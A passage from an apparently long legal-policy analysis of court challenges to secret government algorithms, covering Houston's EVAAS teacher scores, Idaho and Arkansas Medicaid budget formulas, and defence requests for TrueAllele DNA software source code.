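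Houston's lawyers tried to distinguish the controllers' case by pointing to the explanatory material that teachers received, but the controllers had also known how the laboratory generally worked. They also argued that the Constitution does not entitle a teacher to replicate her score to the last decimal point. Smith answered that SAS calculated scores to two decimal places and that a hundredth of a point could change a rating.

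They also argued that the score was only one factor for a hearing officer to consider. That argument had succeeded in Wisconsin, but it failed here because the district's own policies put its reliance on the score in writing. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. In a footnote, he cited *Loomis* as a contrasting case, in which the score did not determine the outcome.

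Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger than the controllers' in one respect, because laboratories agree on how to find cocaine in urine, whereas the district itself acknowledged a vigorous academic debate about value-added models. That difference also weakens the analogy between the cases. A second laboratory can test the same sample with its own equipment, without the first laboratory's secrets, and the results should agree. Rothstein tried something similar by running a different value-added model on Houston's data, and VAMboozled! reports that it gave "quite different rankings and scores." That was a reason not to trust either model too far, but an expert would have needed SAS's own method to show that SAS had miscalculated anything.

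### Dropping the policy and keeping the secret

The district argued that the Due Process Clause did not empower teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed but said those secrets gave the district no right to violate its employees' rights. If an agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, he wrote, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

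This puts the burden on the party that chose the secret system. The district could have bought a method that it was free to explain, or asked SAS for better terms before signing. SAS loses a use for its product but keeps its trade secrets. A court also avoids deciding which experts may see the code, a question that delayed the New York parole case over COMPAS.

The remedy does little for a teacher who wants to know whether her score was wrong, because nobody recalculates it. A teacher who resigned two years earlier with a "well below" rating does not get a corrected rating. The remedy also works only against government agencies, so it would not help an applicant refused a loan by a private lender.

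### Correct scores and good scores

In a footnote, Smith defined the accuracy that the teachers had a right to verify. A score was "accurate" if SAS had correctly calculated it according to its own algorithms, using the right data and properly working software that had gone through suitable testing and quality control. The right data included correct test scores for the teacher's own pupils and for all the pupils SAS compared them with. Smith said that whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question.

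On that separate question, the teachers' experts reported that scores varied widely from year to year. They also reported that teachers of English-language learners were less likely to show added value, with no way to tell whether the cause was their teaching or the model. Teachers whose pupils already had very high marks seldom scored well, apparently because the tests left little room for improvement.

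Rothstein also found that EVAAS overstated its precision, which matters because the index is divided by the standard error. A teacher whose pupils fall 3 points short has an index of −1.5 if the true standard error is 2. If the model puts it at 1.4, her index becomes −2.14 and she drops a band, even though every step follows SAS's method. The account of these findings in VAMboozled! comes from the side that commissioned them. The district replied that much of the academic community had endorsed value-added models and that 42 states used some measure of pupil performance to evaluate teachers.

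None of this had much effect on the constitutional claims. The teachers argued that using EVAAS violated substantive due process, which forbids government to act irrationally even if its procedures are fair. That standard is easy for governments to meet. Rothstein had agreed under questioning that EVAAS scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith concluded that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools." He drew on three earlier rulings from other states, including one in which a Tennessee court reasoned that a state may rely on scores with a confidence level of 68 percent because civil trials turn on a likelihood of just over 50 percent. The comparison is weak because a statistical confidence level is not the probability that a particular teacher's rating is right. The lenient standard would probably have led to the same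 result without it.

The vagueness claim failed because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, and a rule can be unfair or prone to error without being vague. In their last claim, which concerned equal protection, the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors adjust their ratings of classroom teaching to match EVAAS, so that supposedly independent ratings merely repeated the scores. The district denied this, and Smith found a genuine dispute about the facts. He still rejected the claim because he did not see how the practice sorted teachers into classes, and he had already found the scores rational enough.

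The teachers therefore had a strong claim to check SAS's calculation but almost no constitutional claim against its formula. A certificate of group fairness, showing for example that teachers of English-language learners receive ratings similar to those of other teachers, would have been relevant to the part of the case they lost.

### What a proof of correct calculation could settle

A proof of inference comes much closer to what Smith said was missing. SAS could commit to its program and to the full set of test records, then give each teacher a proof that the committed program had produced her score from those records. This would show that SAS had used the same program for her and her colleagues, and that nobody had altered her score afterwards.

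The proof would still verify if a clerk had credited a pupil to the wrong teacher. SAS could open the entries for a teacher's own pupils for her to check against her class list, but it could hardly show her the entries for every other child in the district. If all the teachers received the same commitment and each checked her own pupils, together they could cover much of the data. However, nearly all of them would have to take part, and in some grades the calculation also used pupils from the rest of Texas.

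The proof also would not reveal a mistake in the code, such as one that left out pupils whom SAS's written method counts. SAS could instead prove that the score follows from the written equations, but only if someone had first set them out precisely enough to define what was being proved. An auditor would still have to investigate whether SAS's staff had suitably tested and maintained the software, since that is a fact about how they worked. The proof would not make scores easier to correct either, since a rerun that changed every teacher's score would require a new proof for each teacher.

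A court would also have to decide whether checking a proof counts as testing the evidence on one's own behalf. A later dispute over *Banks* suggests how judges might divide. Justin Grimsrud, another air traffic controller, lost his job after a urine test showed cocaine. This time the collector had split the sample into two bottles, and when Grimsrud contested the result, a second laboratory tested the other bottle and also found cocaine. He wanted further tests, including a DNA test to check whether the urine was his. The government first told him that the samples no longer existed, then found them and refused to allow the tests.

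In *Grimsrud v. Department of Transportation* (2018), the Federal Circuit declined to rehear Grimsrud's case. Judge Lourie, joined by one colleague, thought the second test satisfied *Banks* because Grimsrud could have chosen any certified laboratory for it. Judge Newman, also joined by one colleague, replied that *Banks* had required the agency to hand over the samples themselves. Lourie's view is encouraging for a vendor that offers proofs, since it accepts a check done under the government's rules. But the second laboratory could confirm only that the bottle contained cocaine, not whose urine it was. A teacher with a valid proof would be in a similar position if she suspected that SAS had used another class's results.

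### The settlement and later cases

The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and paid $237,000 in legal fees. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district would no longer dismiss teachers based on "unverifiable" scores. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union's national organisation, gives the condition more fully: the district may not use a value-added score to terminate a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge it. The agreement does not forbid secret scores as such, so SAS or a competitor could try to satisfy it with cryptographic proofs. The local union's president thought the practice was over anyway, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, before the ruling, and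 Loewus found that it had not hired a replacement.

Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, and a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts. Still, *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) notes that federal challenges to value-added models had failed before this one.

A federal court in West Virginia reached a similar result for home care in September 2016, eight months before the Houston opinion. The state's Medicaid programme used a contractor's secret algorithm to set yearly budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and sent them letters that gave the amount without explaining it. The judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their due process claim and ordered the state to restore their budgets to 2014 levels if it had since cut them. The state dropped the algorithm and proposed a public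 table of base budgets by age and living arrangement, with fixed additions for particular needs and a way to ask for more.

Without citing the Houston case, the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia agreed in March 2018 to phase out its order in *T. v. Bowling*. Recipients could now work out their own budgets and identify a misapplied figure. Some still objected that they could not tell how officials would distinguish "extremely serious" behaviour problems from "moderately serious" ones, and that the new budgets would be too small. The judge replied that due process concerned the procedure rather than the size of the budgets.

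An error in the state's own court papers had already shown the value of a public formula. To show how the tables worked, the state's lawyers had calculated a budget of $47,087 to $53,035 for an adult living with family who had extremely serious behaviour problems and needed help with motor skills. The judge added up the published figures and got $48,406 to $54,354. The lawyers had added the amount for a less serious behaviour problem, which would have left the person $1,319 short.

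## Home-care budgets set by formula: Idaho and Arkansas

The Houston teachers settled before anyone could establish whether SAS had scored any of them wrongly. Disabled adults in Idaho who sued over a secret benefit formula got further. They obtained the formula and the records behind it, and their lawyers questioned the responsible officials under oath.

Medicaid, the public health insurance that US states run partly with federal money, will pay for some people with developmental disabilities to live in an institution. Idaho also lets them live at home or in the community and pays for help there. A formula set the yearly budgets for this help, which about 3,600 people were receiving when their case became a class action. In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare notified participants of new budgets. Some fell by as much as 42 percent, according to the complaint posted by the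 ACLU of Idaho (2019). The department refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets," according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the participants' own lawyers.

Idaho's use of the term "trade secret" was odd, because the department had built its own tool and had no competitor that could profit from it. In Houston, a private company owned the method and had competitors.

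### How the tool set a budget

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. Each year an assessor visited the participant and someone who knew her well, usually a guardian or relative, and filled in a six-page inventory of her needs. For help with using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent," "supervision," "assistance" and "total support." The assessor then typed the answers into a computer form, and the software gave each one a dollar amount:

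budget = starting sum + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ,

where each a is the amount, positive or negative, for one answer. For K.C., one of the plaintiffs, the starting sum in 2011 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangement, which brought her to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

Anyone with the list of amounts could check such a sum by hand, but it was harder to find out why it had changed. The department's notice included copies of the participant's completed forms but did not explain why her budget was lower than the year before. An assessor might have changed an answer, or the department might have changed the amount attached to the same answer. Courthouse News Service reported that the benchmark budget had dropped from $54,965 to $24,476. K.C. would not have learned much even from that figure, because larger additions for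 particular needs could have made up some of the difference.

### Winning disclosure

Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts early in the case. He ordered the department to restore the old budgets and barred it from reducing them again until the court had approved its notices and participants could copy the documents behind their budget calculations. The order restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

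The department appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho, disagreed in 2015. It held that participants had a property interest in their benefits and that the notice gave them too little detail to prepare a response.

The two sides then agreed on access. Under the terms they put to Winmill, participants and applicants may inspect and copy the department's past, present and future budget methods and the data behind them. The public may also see the methods. The department may redact only information that would identify a participant or that another lawful privilege protects. The US District Court for the District of Idaho issued its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) after a hearing that June.

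Winmill ordered the department to pay $400,234.26 for four years of legal work. The department had asked him to defer $173,547.50 of that, including fees for investigating the budget tool. He refused because understanding the tool had been crucial to the winning arguments. Eppink (2023), one of the participants' lawyers, told a US Senate committee in *AI in Government* that families had gained access to the algorithms only through litigation.

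### What the records showed

The department had derived its dollar amounts from participants' files for 2009 and 2010, and most of those files were unusable.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---:|
| Collected | 3,512 |
| Discarded as plainly wrong | about 1,300 |
| Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems | 643 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

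Other records were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The software rejected 265 of the 998 records it loaded, and the department did not ask why at the time. A later analysis found that those records lacked crucial assessment data. Winmill put the total loss at 66 percent, which is about right if the count leaves out the first 1,300 records removed. Of all 3,512 records, 79 percent were lost.

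The department replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Winmill considered this irrelevant because so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control. His view also has statistical support, since a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from leaving out certain kinds of people. If files on people with complicated needs were more often incomplete, amounts calculated from the complete files would be too low for them, regardless of sample size. The opinion does not establish that this happened, but it records that the department's research analyst, Derrick Snow, found one region substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in how that region kept its database.

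Testing might have shown whether the gaps mattered. The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never counted how many people received too little, or checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. A programme manager, Jean Christensen, testified that the department had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit was under way.

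The best evidence about results came from a process that the department had since abolished, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure on request. These reviews raised 62 percent of the budgets they covered. People who expected an increase were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so the share of all budgets that were too low must have been smaller. Officials estimated it at 10 to 15 percent, or 360 to 540 of the programme's 3,600 people.

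In its defence, the department showed that the average participant spent less than her budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics." He applied the *Mathews* test and treated the known error rate as a reason to require testing and a better appeals process.

West Virginia's home-care formula had a similar weakness. The US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia recorded that the formula's vendor, APS Healthcare, treated the factors, their weights and the overall method as proprietary. The Dominion Post reported that the algorithm had set some clients' budgets too high since 2011 and routinely set others too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the public table that replaced the algorithm let each client check her own figure.

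In Idaho, the errors in the 2009 and 2010 files raised the question of whether the rule was valid. Winmill's opinion identifies no bug in the software. A participant could have confirmed every answer on her form, added up the amounts and found the total correct, even though the amounts came from a fifth of the files and nobody had tested them. A proof of inference would also have passed, because it shows only that the software applied the formula correctly.

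Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and so violated due process. The Houston teachers got no such ruling on the formula behind their scores. Winmill was more cautious about the remedy, because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool. He ordered the department to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, and added that he was not requiring perfection.

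### An appeal that few could manage alone

A good appeal process matters if a formula will be wrong for one person in ten. In Idaho, appeals went first to Christensen or a colleague, who could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, so Christensen used her own judgment. Participants she turned down learned the result but not the reason. A hearing officer could later send a care plan back for another review but could not change the budget.

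Winmill ordered the department to define the standard in writing, specify what documents would meet it and give reasons for refusals. He also rejected its latest draft notice because of one checkbox, which an assessor could tick to show that she had "observed or verified" a change. An assessor who had relied on someone else's comments could tick the box without naming that person, so the participant would not know what to dispute.

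Another obstacle was a copyrighted test booklet of roughly 20 pages, which assessors used to rate abilities such as dressing and eating, and problems such as damaging property. They then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the booklet but not copy the questions or answers, and it kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that it would lose sales and that people would prepare their answers in advance.

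Here the likely mistakes were in the input data: a misjudged ability, a miscopied score or a wrong total. Winmill found that participants could not prove such mistakes to a hearing officer who was not allowed to see the booklet, and that this problem outweighed the publisher's concerns. He suggested a protective order and access to only the pages needed, usually the scoring pages and worksheets. The later settlement went further and gave participants copies of their completed booklets if they signed a form acknowledging the copyright.

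Many of the people entitled to the documents still could have made little use of them. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 of them also had no close relative living with them. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who had helped with appeals, said that most of her clients could not read the notice. Gathering records and finding witnesses took hours, and a hearing usually lasted another two to four hours. The department did not specifically pay anyone for this work. When a lawyer asked Christensen how it made sure that people without family or a willing volunteer could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

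Winmill ruled that before confirming a cut, the department must get a commitment from a competent person to help each participant affected. This goes beyond disclosure because it makes the department responsible for whether someone can use the information it discloses.

A helper of that sort could notice that an assessor had written "assistance" for a person who needs "total support," but she could hardly have discovered the problems with the 3,512 files, which belonged to other people. Much of what the court knew about those files came from Snow's deposition, a session of sworn questioning before trial. Showing that the department had built its formula on poor data required lawyers who could compel an official to answer and experts who could interpret the answers.

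### A new tool with a secret manual

In January 2017 Winmill approved a settlement under which the department would replace the tool. A working group that included the participants' lawyers compared three assessments, and the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. An assessor interviews the participant and rates each of 49 items from 0 to 4 for the type, frequency and duration of support needed.

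In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described the department's proposal to give each participant all her ratings, the scoring key, the hours of service assumed for someone at her level and the price of each service. The association would not release the manual on what assessors should consider when choosing a rating. Participants' lawyers wanted anyone facing a cut to be able to request it. The association sold the manual on its website, where it set out qualifications for buyers but did not require buyers to certify that they met them.

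Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let the department withhold the manual throughout an appeal, saying this "defies logic." Without the manual, a participant could not effectively question an assessor who insisted that a rating was right. Dale left open a compromise in which independent assessors with access to the manual would help participants and testify for them. The association had already told the department that it would not let participants have the manual under any circumstances, and its contract had expired that June.

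Most of the arithmetic in the assessment that Dale called a "black box" would have been open, but guidance for human judgment was missing. A zero-knowledge proof of the arithmetic would not help a participant who thought she should have received a 3 instead of a 2 for help with "interacting with community members."

The department asked the court to reconsider and lost in March 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). By then it had missed the court's June 2022 deadline for the new system. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt, mainly because it had postponed the launch without asking him for more time. He did not blame it for choosing an assessment with a secret manual, since apparently nobody in the working group had foreseen the problem. He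 wrote that with more foresight, the department would have asked at the start whether the manual could be public. He ordered the department to pay a year of the participants' legal costs for monitoring the settlement. He left the choice of a new tool to the parties and a special master, an outside expert he had appointed to oversee the work.

The 2025 ruling left the right to the manual intact, but participants still had no new system. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as back at "square one" in January 2026 and says the court ordered a completely different model. According to Winmill, however, the department had to start again because the association would no longer work with Idaho. News From The States (2026) reported that legislators then cut $21.8 million from payments to care providers, partly undoing raises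 that some of them said were meant for the new tool.

Idaho in effect ended up with the Houston remedy, in which the agency stops using the secret method and the vendor doesn't have to disclose it. Unlike a school district, which can manage without value-added scores, a care programme needs some way to set budgets. In March 2025 Idaho was still using the tool that Winmill had found unconstitutional nine years earlier, although the settlement lets participants keep their older budget if it is higher.

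### Arkansas: blocked for lack of public notice

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. That year, the state's Department of Human Services began feeding answers from a standard assessment into an algorithm, which placed each person in a "resource utilization group" that determined their hours. The programme, ARChoices, served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

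Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, lost hours that year and sued in federal court, where Judge Marshall heard their case. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours of care a week to about 32.

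The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, says the program harmed nearly half of Arkansas Medicaid recipients, a figure that makes sense only for people in ARChoices. It also describes an amputee who lost care because the assessment showed no "foot problems." That answer may have been literally true, since a missing foot has no sores or infections. If so, the fault lay in a rule that treated having no foot problems as a sign of needing less help. Like Rodríguez with question 19, he could have read the answer on his own form without learning how it had affected his care.

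The state courts blocked the algorithm without deciding whether it measured need correctly. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the method, and barred its use until the department properly adopted a rule.

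Requiring public notice can help expose a bad rule, because doctors and lawyers can criticise it before it takes effect. But it does not give people a way to check their own results, and an agency can give notice and keep the same formula. Arkansas responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt for defying his order, but the state's highest court reversed him by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state also could not simply return to relying on nurses' judgment. In an email filed with the court, a federal Medicaid official wrote that the government would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion," according to the newspaper.

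The department later adopted a new rule, and the trial court lifted its injunction. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), Justice Womack therefore dismissed the state's remaining appeal as moot.

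## DNA-matching software and the terms of protective orders

TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, has about 170,000 lines of source code, so nobody could check it by hand as they could Idaho's budget formula, which was a list of dollar amounts. Prosecutors relied on the program in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), in which the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, ruled that the defendant's expert could examine the code under a protective order. Most courts that have faced the same request have refused it, and even in New Jersey the two sides could not agree on what the expert would be allowed to do.

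### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory builds a DNA profile by measuring short repeated stretches of DNA at set places on the chromosomes, called loci. A person normally has at most two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. A swab that shows five alleles at one locus therefore probably holds DNA from at least three people. Working out who contributed what is hard, because people share alleles, small samples lose some of them, and the copying process adds false peaks known as stutter. Probabilistic genotyping software tries many combinations of possible contributors and calculates how well each would explain the measurements. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

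LR = P(measurements if the suspect contributed) / P(measurements if an unrelated person contributed instead).

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 supports the second. The ratio is not the odds that the suspect left the DNA, because those also depend on the other evidence. Suppose 10,000 people were equally likely to have left it, and the suspect's ratio is 1,000. The odds that the suspect left it then rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:10, a probability of 9 percent. In *State of Minnesota v. Exavier Lloyd Porter*, a 2024 ruling on a similar program, the Minnesota District Court warned against confusing the ratio with these odds. The New Jersey judges did not clearly separate the two when they defined the ratio.

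### Pickett's request for the code

According to prosecutors, Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara fired into a crowd in Jersey City in April 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett took as he fled. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the swabs from the guns were not good enough for that method. Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, analysed the laboratory's data and linked Pickett to the revolver as well, but did not link Ferrara to anything.

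At the time, New Jersey's criminal courts applied the Frye test, which admits a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific field generally accepts it. They have since moved to a reliability standard closer to the federal one. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the state for two days at a Frye hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, the records of bugs and changes, and the material from the company's tests. The trial judge refused in June 2020, and an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021.

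They held that a defendant must first show a "particularized need" for the code, and they gave trial judges four factors to consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
4. anything else particular to the case.

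Pickett met this test largely because Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, wrote a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed to see and why. In 2020 the same court had overturned an order to disclose a ballistics scanner's algorithms, because the defendant in that case had put nothing concrete in the record to support it. A defendant therefore needs an expert who can describe likely faults in code the expert has not read.

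Under the fourth factor, the judges noted that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A laboratory can check a breathalyzer against a blood sample, but no measurement shows whether a ratio of 11 trillion should have been 11 million. The judges concluded that examining the code was the closest substitute for such a measurement. Laboratories can, however, mix DNA from known people and check whether the program's ratios favor including those people and excluding others. These tests don't show whether the ratios are the right size.

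In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court had already ordered the manufacturer Draeger to produce source code for independent review. The code ran the Alcotest 7110, a breathalyzer whose readings can be checked. According to a defence lawyers' association that took part in Pickett's appeal, the reviewers found two errors that had affected how prosecutors used the results. The court still allowed use of the device, subject to conditions.

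The state answered Pickett with 36 validation studies, in which Cybergenetics or crime laboratories had tested TrueAllele on DNA samples. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. The judges objected mainly that none of the 36 had examined whether the code correctly implemented the published method.

*Clinic Files Brief for Upturn on Probabilistic Genotyping* (2020), from Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, describes a brief supporting independent review, filed for Upturn, a nonprofit that works on fairness in technology. Upturn told the court that Cybergenetics had analysed Pickett's samples with a newer version of the program than any the studies had tested. Pickett could have used a proof of inference to check which version ran, but not whether the changes since the last study had introduced a fault.

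### Two sets of terms

Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert inspect its code under conditions the company set, and the defence proposed a different protective order.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A company representative present, with constant video recording | None listed |
| Notes | Handwritten only, then handed to the company | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
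| Running the code | Not possible | Expert may use "necessary software" |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1,000,000, plus responsibility for other losses | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |
| Competitors | No developers of rival products, and nobody with a commercial, research or employment interest in them | No developers of rival products, and nobody with a commercial or employment interest in them |

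The ban on running the code would probably have hidden more faults than any of the other terms. Suppose Adams suspected that TrueAllele mishandled peaks near some cut-off. If he could run the code, he could enter one peak just above the cut-off and another just below it, and compare the results at each step. Otherwise he would have to trace both values by hand through every routine that used them. Perlin argued against disclosure by estimating that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the whole program, but the judges took this as evidence that an inspection by eye would not be meaningful.

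Handwritten notes make it harder to record a fault and to prove it later. One wrong bracket or minus sign can change what a line of code does, and an expert copying the line by hand can easily introduce such an error or fail to copy one that is there. Without screenshots, Adams would also have trouble showing a judge what he had seen. The first offer also barred him from using email or the internet during the inspection, so he could not have sent a puzzling passage to a statistician or a biologist. Such help is more important because, as prosecutors have since stressed, Adams admitted in another case that he had no background in either subject.

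Supervision and video would have shown Cybergenetics which parts of the code the expert spent time on. Perlin was also the state's witness, so he could have used this to prepare his answers before the defence questioned him. The expert's notes would have revealed even more, but the company later dropped its demand for them.

The $1,000,000 penalty might have left nobody willing to examine the code. It applied to careless mistakes as well as deliberate leaks, and the state also wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 of liability insurance. Adams doubted that any expert would accept such terms. The federal court in Northern California, which hears many disputes between technology companies, publishes a model protective order for patent cases. It contains no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the source code, even though the opposing parties may be competitors.

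Both sides agreed to exclude competitors, and their versions differed only in Cybergenetics' use of the word "research". That word could have ruled out academics who study rival programs, who are among the people most likely to recognise a bad statistical assumption. The appeal judges left the exact terms to the trial judge, but they called the defence's protections reasonable and said they had found no order as rigid as the one Cybergenetics wanted.

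Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. The court refused on March 2, 2021. Two days later the New Jersey Supreme Court put the ruling on hold so the state could seek permission to appeal, according to the Attorney General of New Jersey's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*.

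### What one defence expert could not tell the next

In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania had already followed the New Jersey decision. She found that the DNA evidence was central to the case, refused to cancel a subpoena for TrueAllele's code, and told the two sides to agree on a protective order. Defence experts then examined the code, but Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on anything they found.

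Perlin later wrote that experts in an earlier case, apparently this one, had inspected the code for a week. At his rate of ten lines an hour, forty hours of reading would cover 400 lines, or about a quarter of one percent of the program. A good reviewer would start with the riskiest parts, so the real coverage was probably better than that figure suggests, but still a small part of the program.

One of the Ellis experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, another Pennsylvania defendant who wanted the code. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit counted it against Anderson that the expert named no particular fault in TrueAllele. The court added that Anderson could have asked for relief from the earlier protective order if the expert had something to report. The request would have been awkward, because the expert could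 hardly explain to Anderson's lawyers why it was worth making without disclosing what he had seen.

The order that Pickett's lawyers proposed had the same drawback, since it limited use of the material to his own defence. Under such terms, an expert who finds a serious fault while working for one defendant cannot tell the next defendant about it unless a judge agrees. Each new defendant has to establish a need for the code again. The vendor wants the order because it restricts disclosure in this way, but a fault can then keep affecting cases after someone outside the company has found it.

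### Does reading code find faults?

The New Jersey judges supported their decision with the history of two other DNA programs. A code review of New York's FST had exposed an undisclosed function. The judges also wrote that independent analysts had reviewed the code of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, and found false results in sixty cases.

STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal within two weeks, which the Attorney General of New Jersey used in asking for permission to appeal. It listed fourteen coding errors. The STRmix team had found three by investigating odd results in use, and the other eleven were found when someone calculated the program's intermediate results separately and compared the two. Outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding any errors that affected its performance. In 20,000 cases from South Australia and New Zealand, an error had affected the ratio 22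 times. Each time the laboratory had corrected the ratio before the case reached court, and no correction was material.

The rebuttal is persuasive about how the errors came to light. The New Jersey judges themselves concede at one point in their opinion that testing detected the STRmix errors first. The figures on harm are less conclusive, because the sixty disputed cases were in Queensland, which the count of 22 does not cover. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, computer scientists who supported Pickett, had told the court that 24 of those cases needed new likelihood ratios. According to the newspaper report that the judges cited, the old and new ratios the newspaper had seen appeared to be the same. In a brief in a later murder case, *Caneiro*, the State of New Jersey accused Heimdahl of seriously misdescribing the STRmix history in both that case and Pickett's.

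STRmix also admits in its rebuttal that some of the errors were already in the code when outsiders inspected it, which helps the defence because it means the inspectors missed them. STRmix shows its code under a non-disclosure agreement with restrictions that the Attorney General compared to those of Cybergenetics. The three inspections are therefore evidence that restricted reading misses real faults, and they do not show what an expert could find if free to run the code while reading it.

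Most of the errors came to light through tests that an outsider cannot easily do. A tester who has only the final ratio cannot compare intermediate results, which are the values that the program produces on the way to its answer.

The Attorney General cited an article on software failures that describes how testers of programs with public source code noticed strange behaviour and then found its cause by reading the code. Cybergenetics offered testing and code reading only separately. Pickett's expert could have tried the program online and read its code in a supervised room, but he could not have changed the code and run it to see the effect.

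### Courts that found testing enough

By early 2021, eighteen courts had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code. The first appeals court to consider the question, in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (Pennsylvania, 2012), relied on two published studies without mentioning that Perlin was an author of both. Later courts cited *Foley* and then one another, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards." The Attorney General objected that many of those courts had heard live testimony, some of it from Adams, and found it unconvincing.

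In *State v. Simmer* (2019), Nebraska's highest court addressed Adams's testimony that TrueAllele had only an "illusion of validation" because nobody had tested it by the standards of software engineering. The court replied that a code review might also have confirmed the program's reliability, but the trial judge could rely on validation studies instead. Perlin had taken no part in ten of them, and his co-authors on the others had put their own reputations at stake. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court likewise found no error in a refusal to order disclosure.

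The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave the fullest defence of this position in March 2026. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification, in a bedroom where he was present. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Under the *Daubert* test, federal courts decide whether a method is reliable by considering factors such as testing, error rates and peer review. The Third Circuit held that TrueAllele passed and that the defence did not need its code to test it.

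Anderson's lawyers had much more to examine than Loomis or the Houston teachers did. They received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the use of a computer running TrueAllele. They also had the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others. They could have mixed profiles from people who had never touched the gun and checked for false matches. Perlin complains in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that they tested nothing. The criticism is fair, because the defence relied on the general likelihood of mistakes. Its expert cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele, but nobody showed that any of them would change a likelihood ratio.

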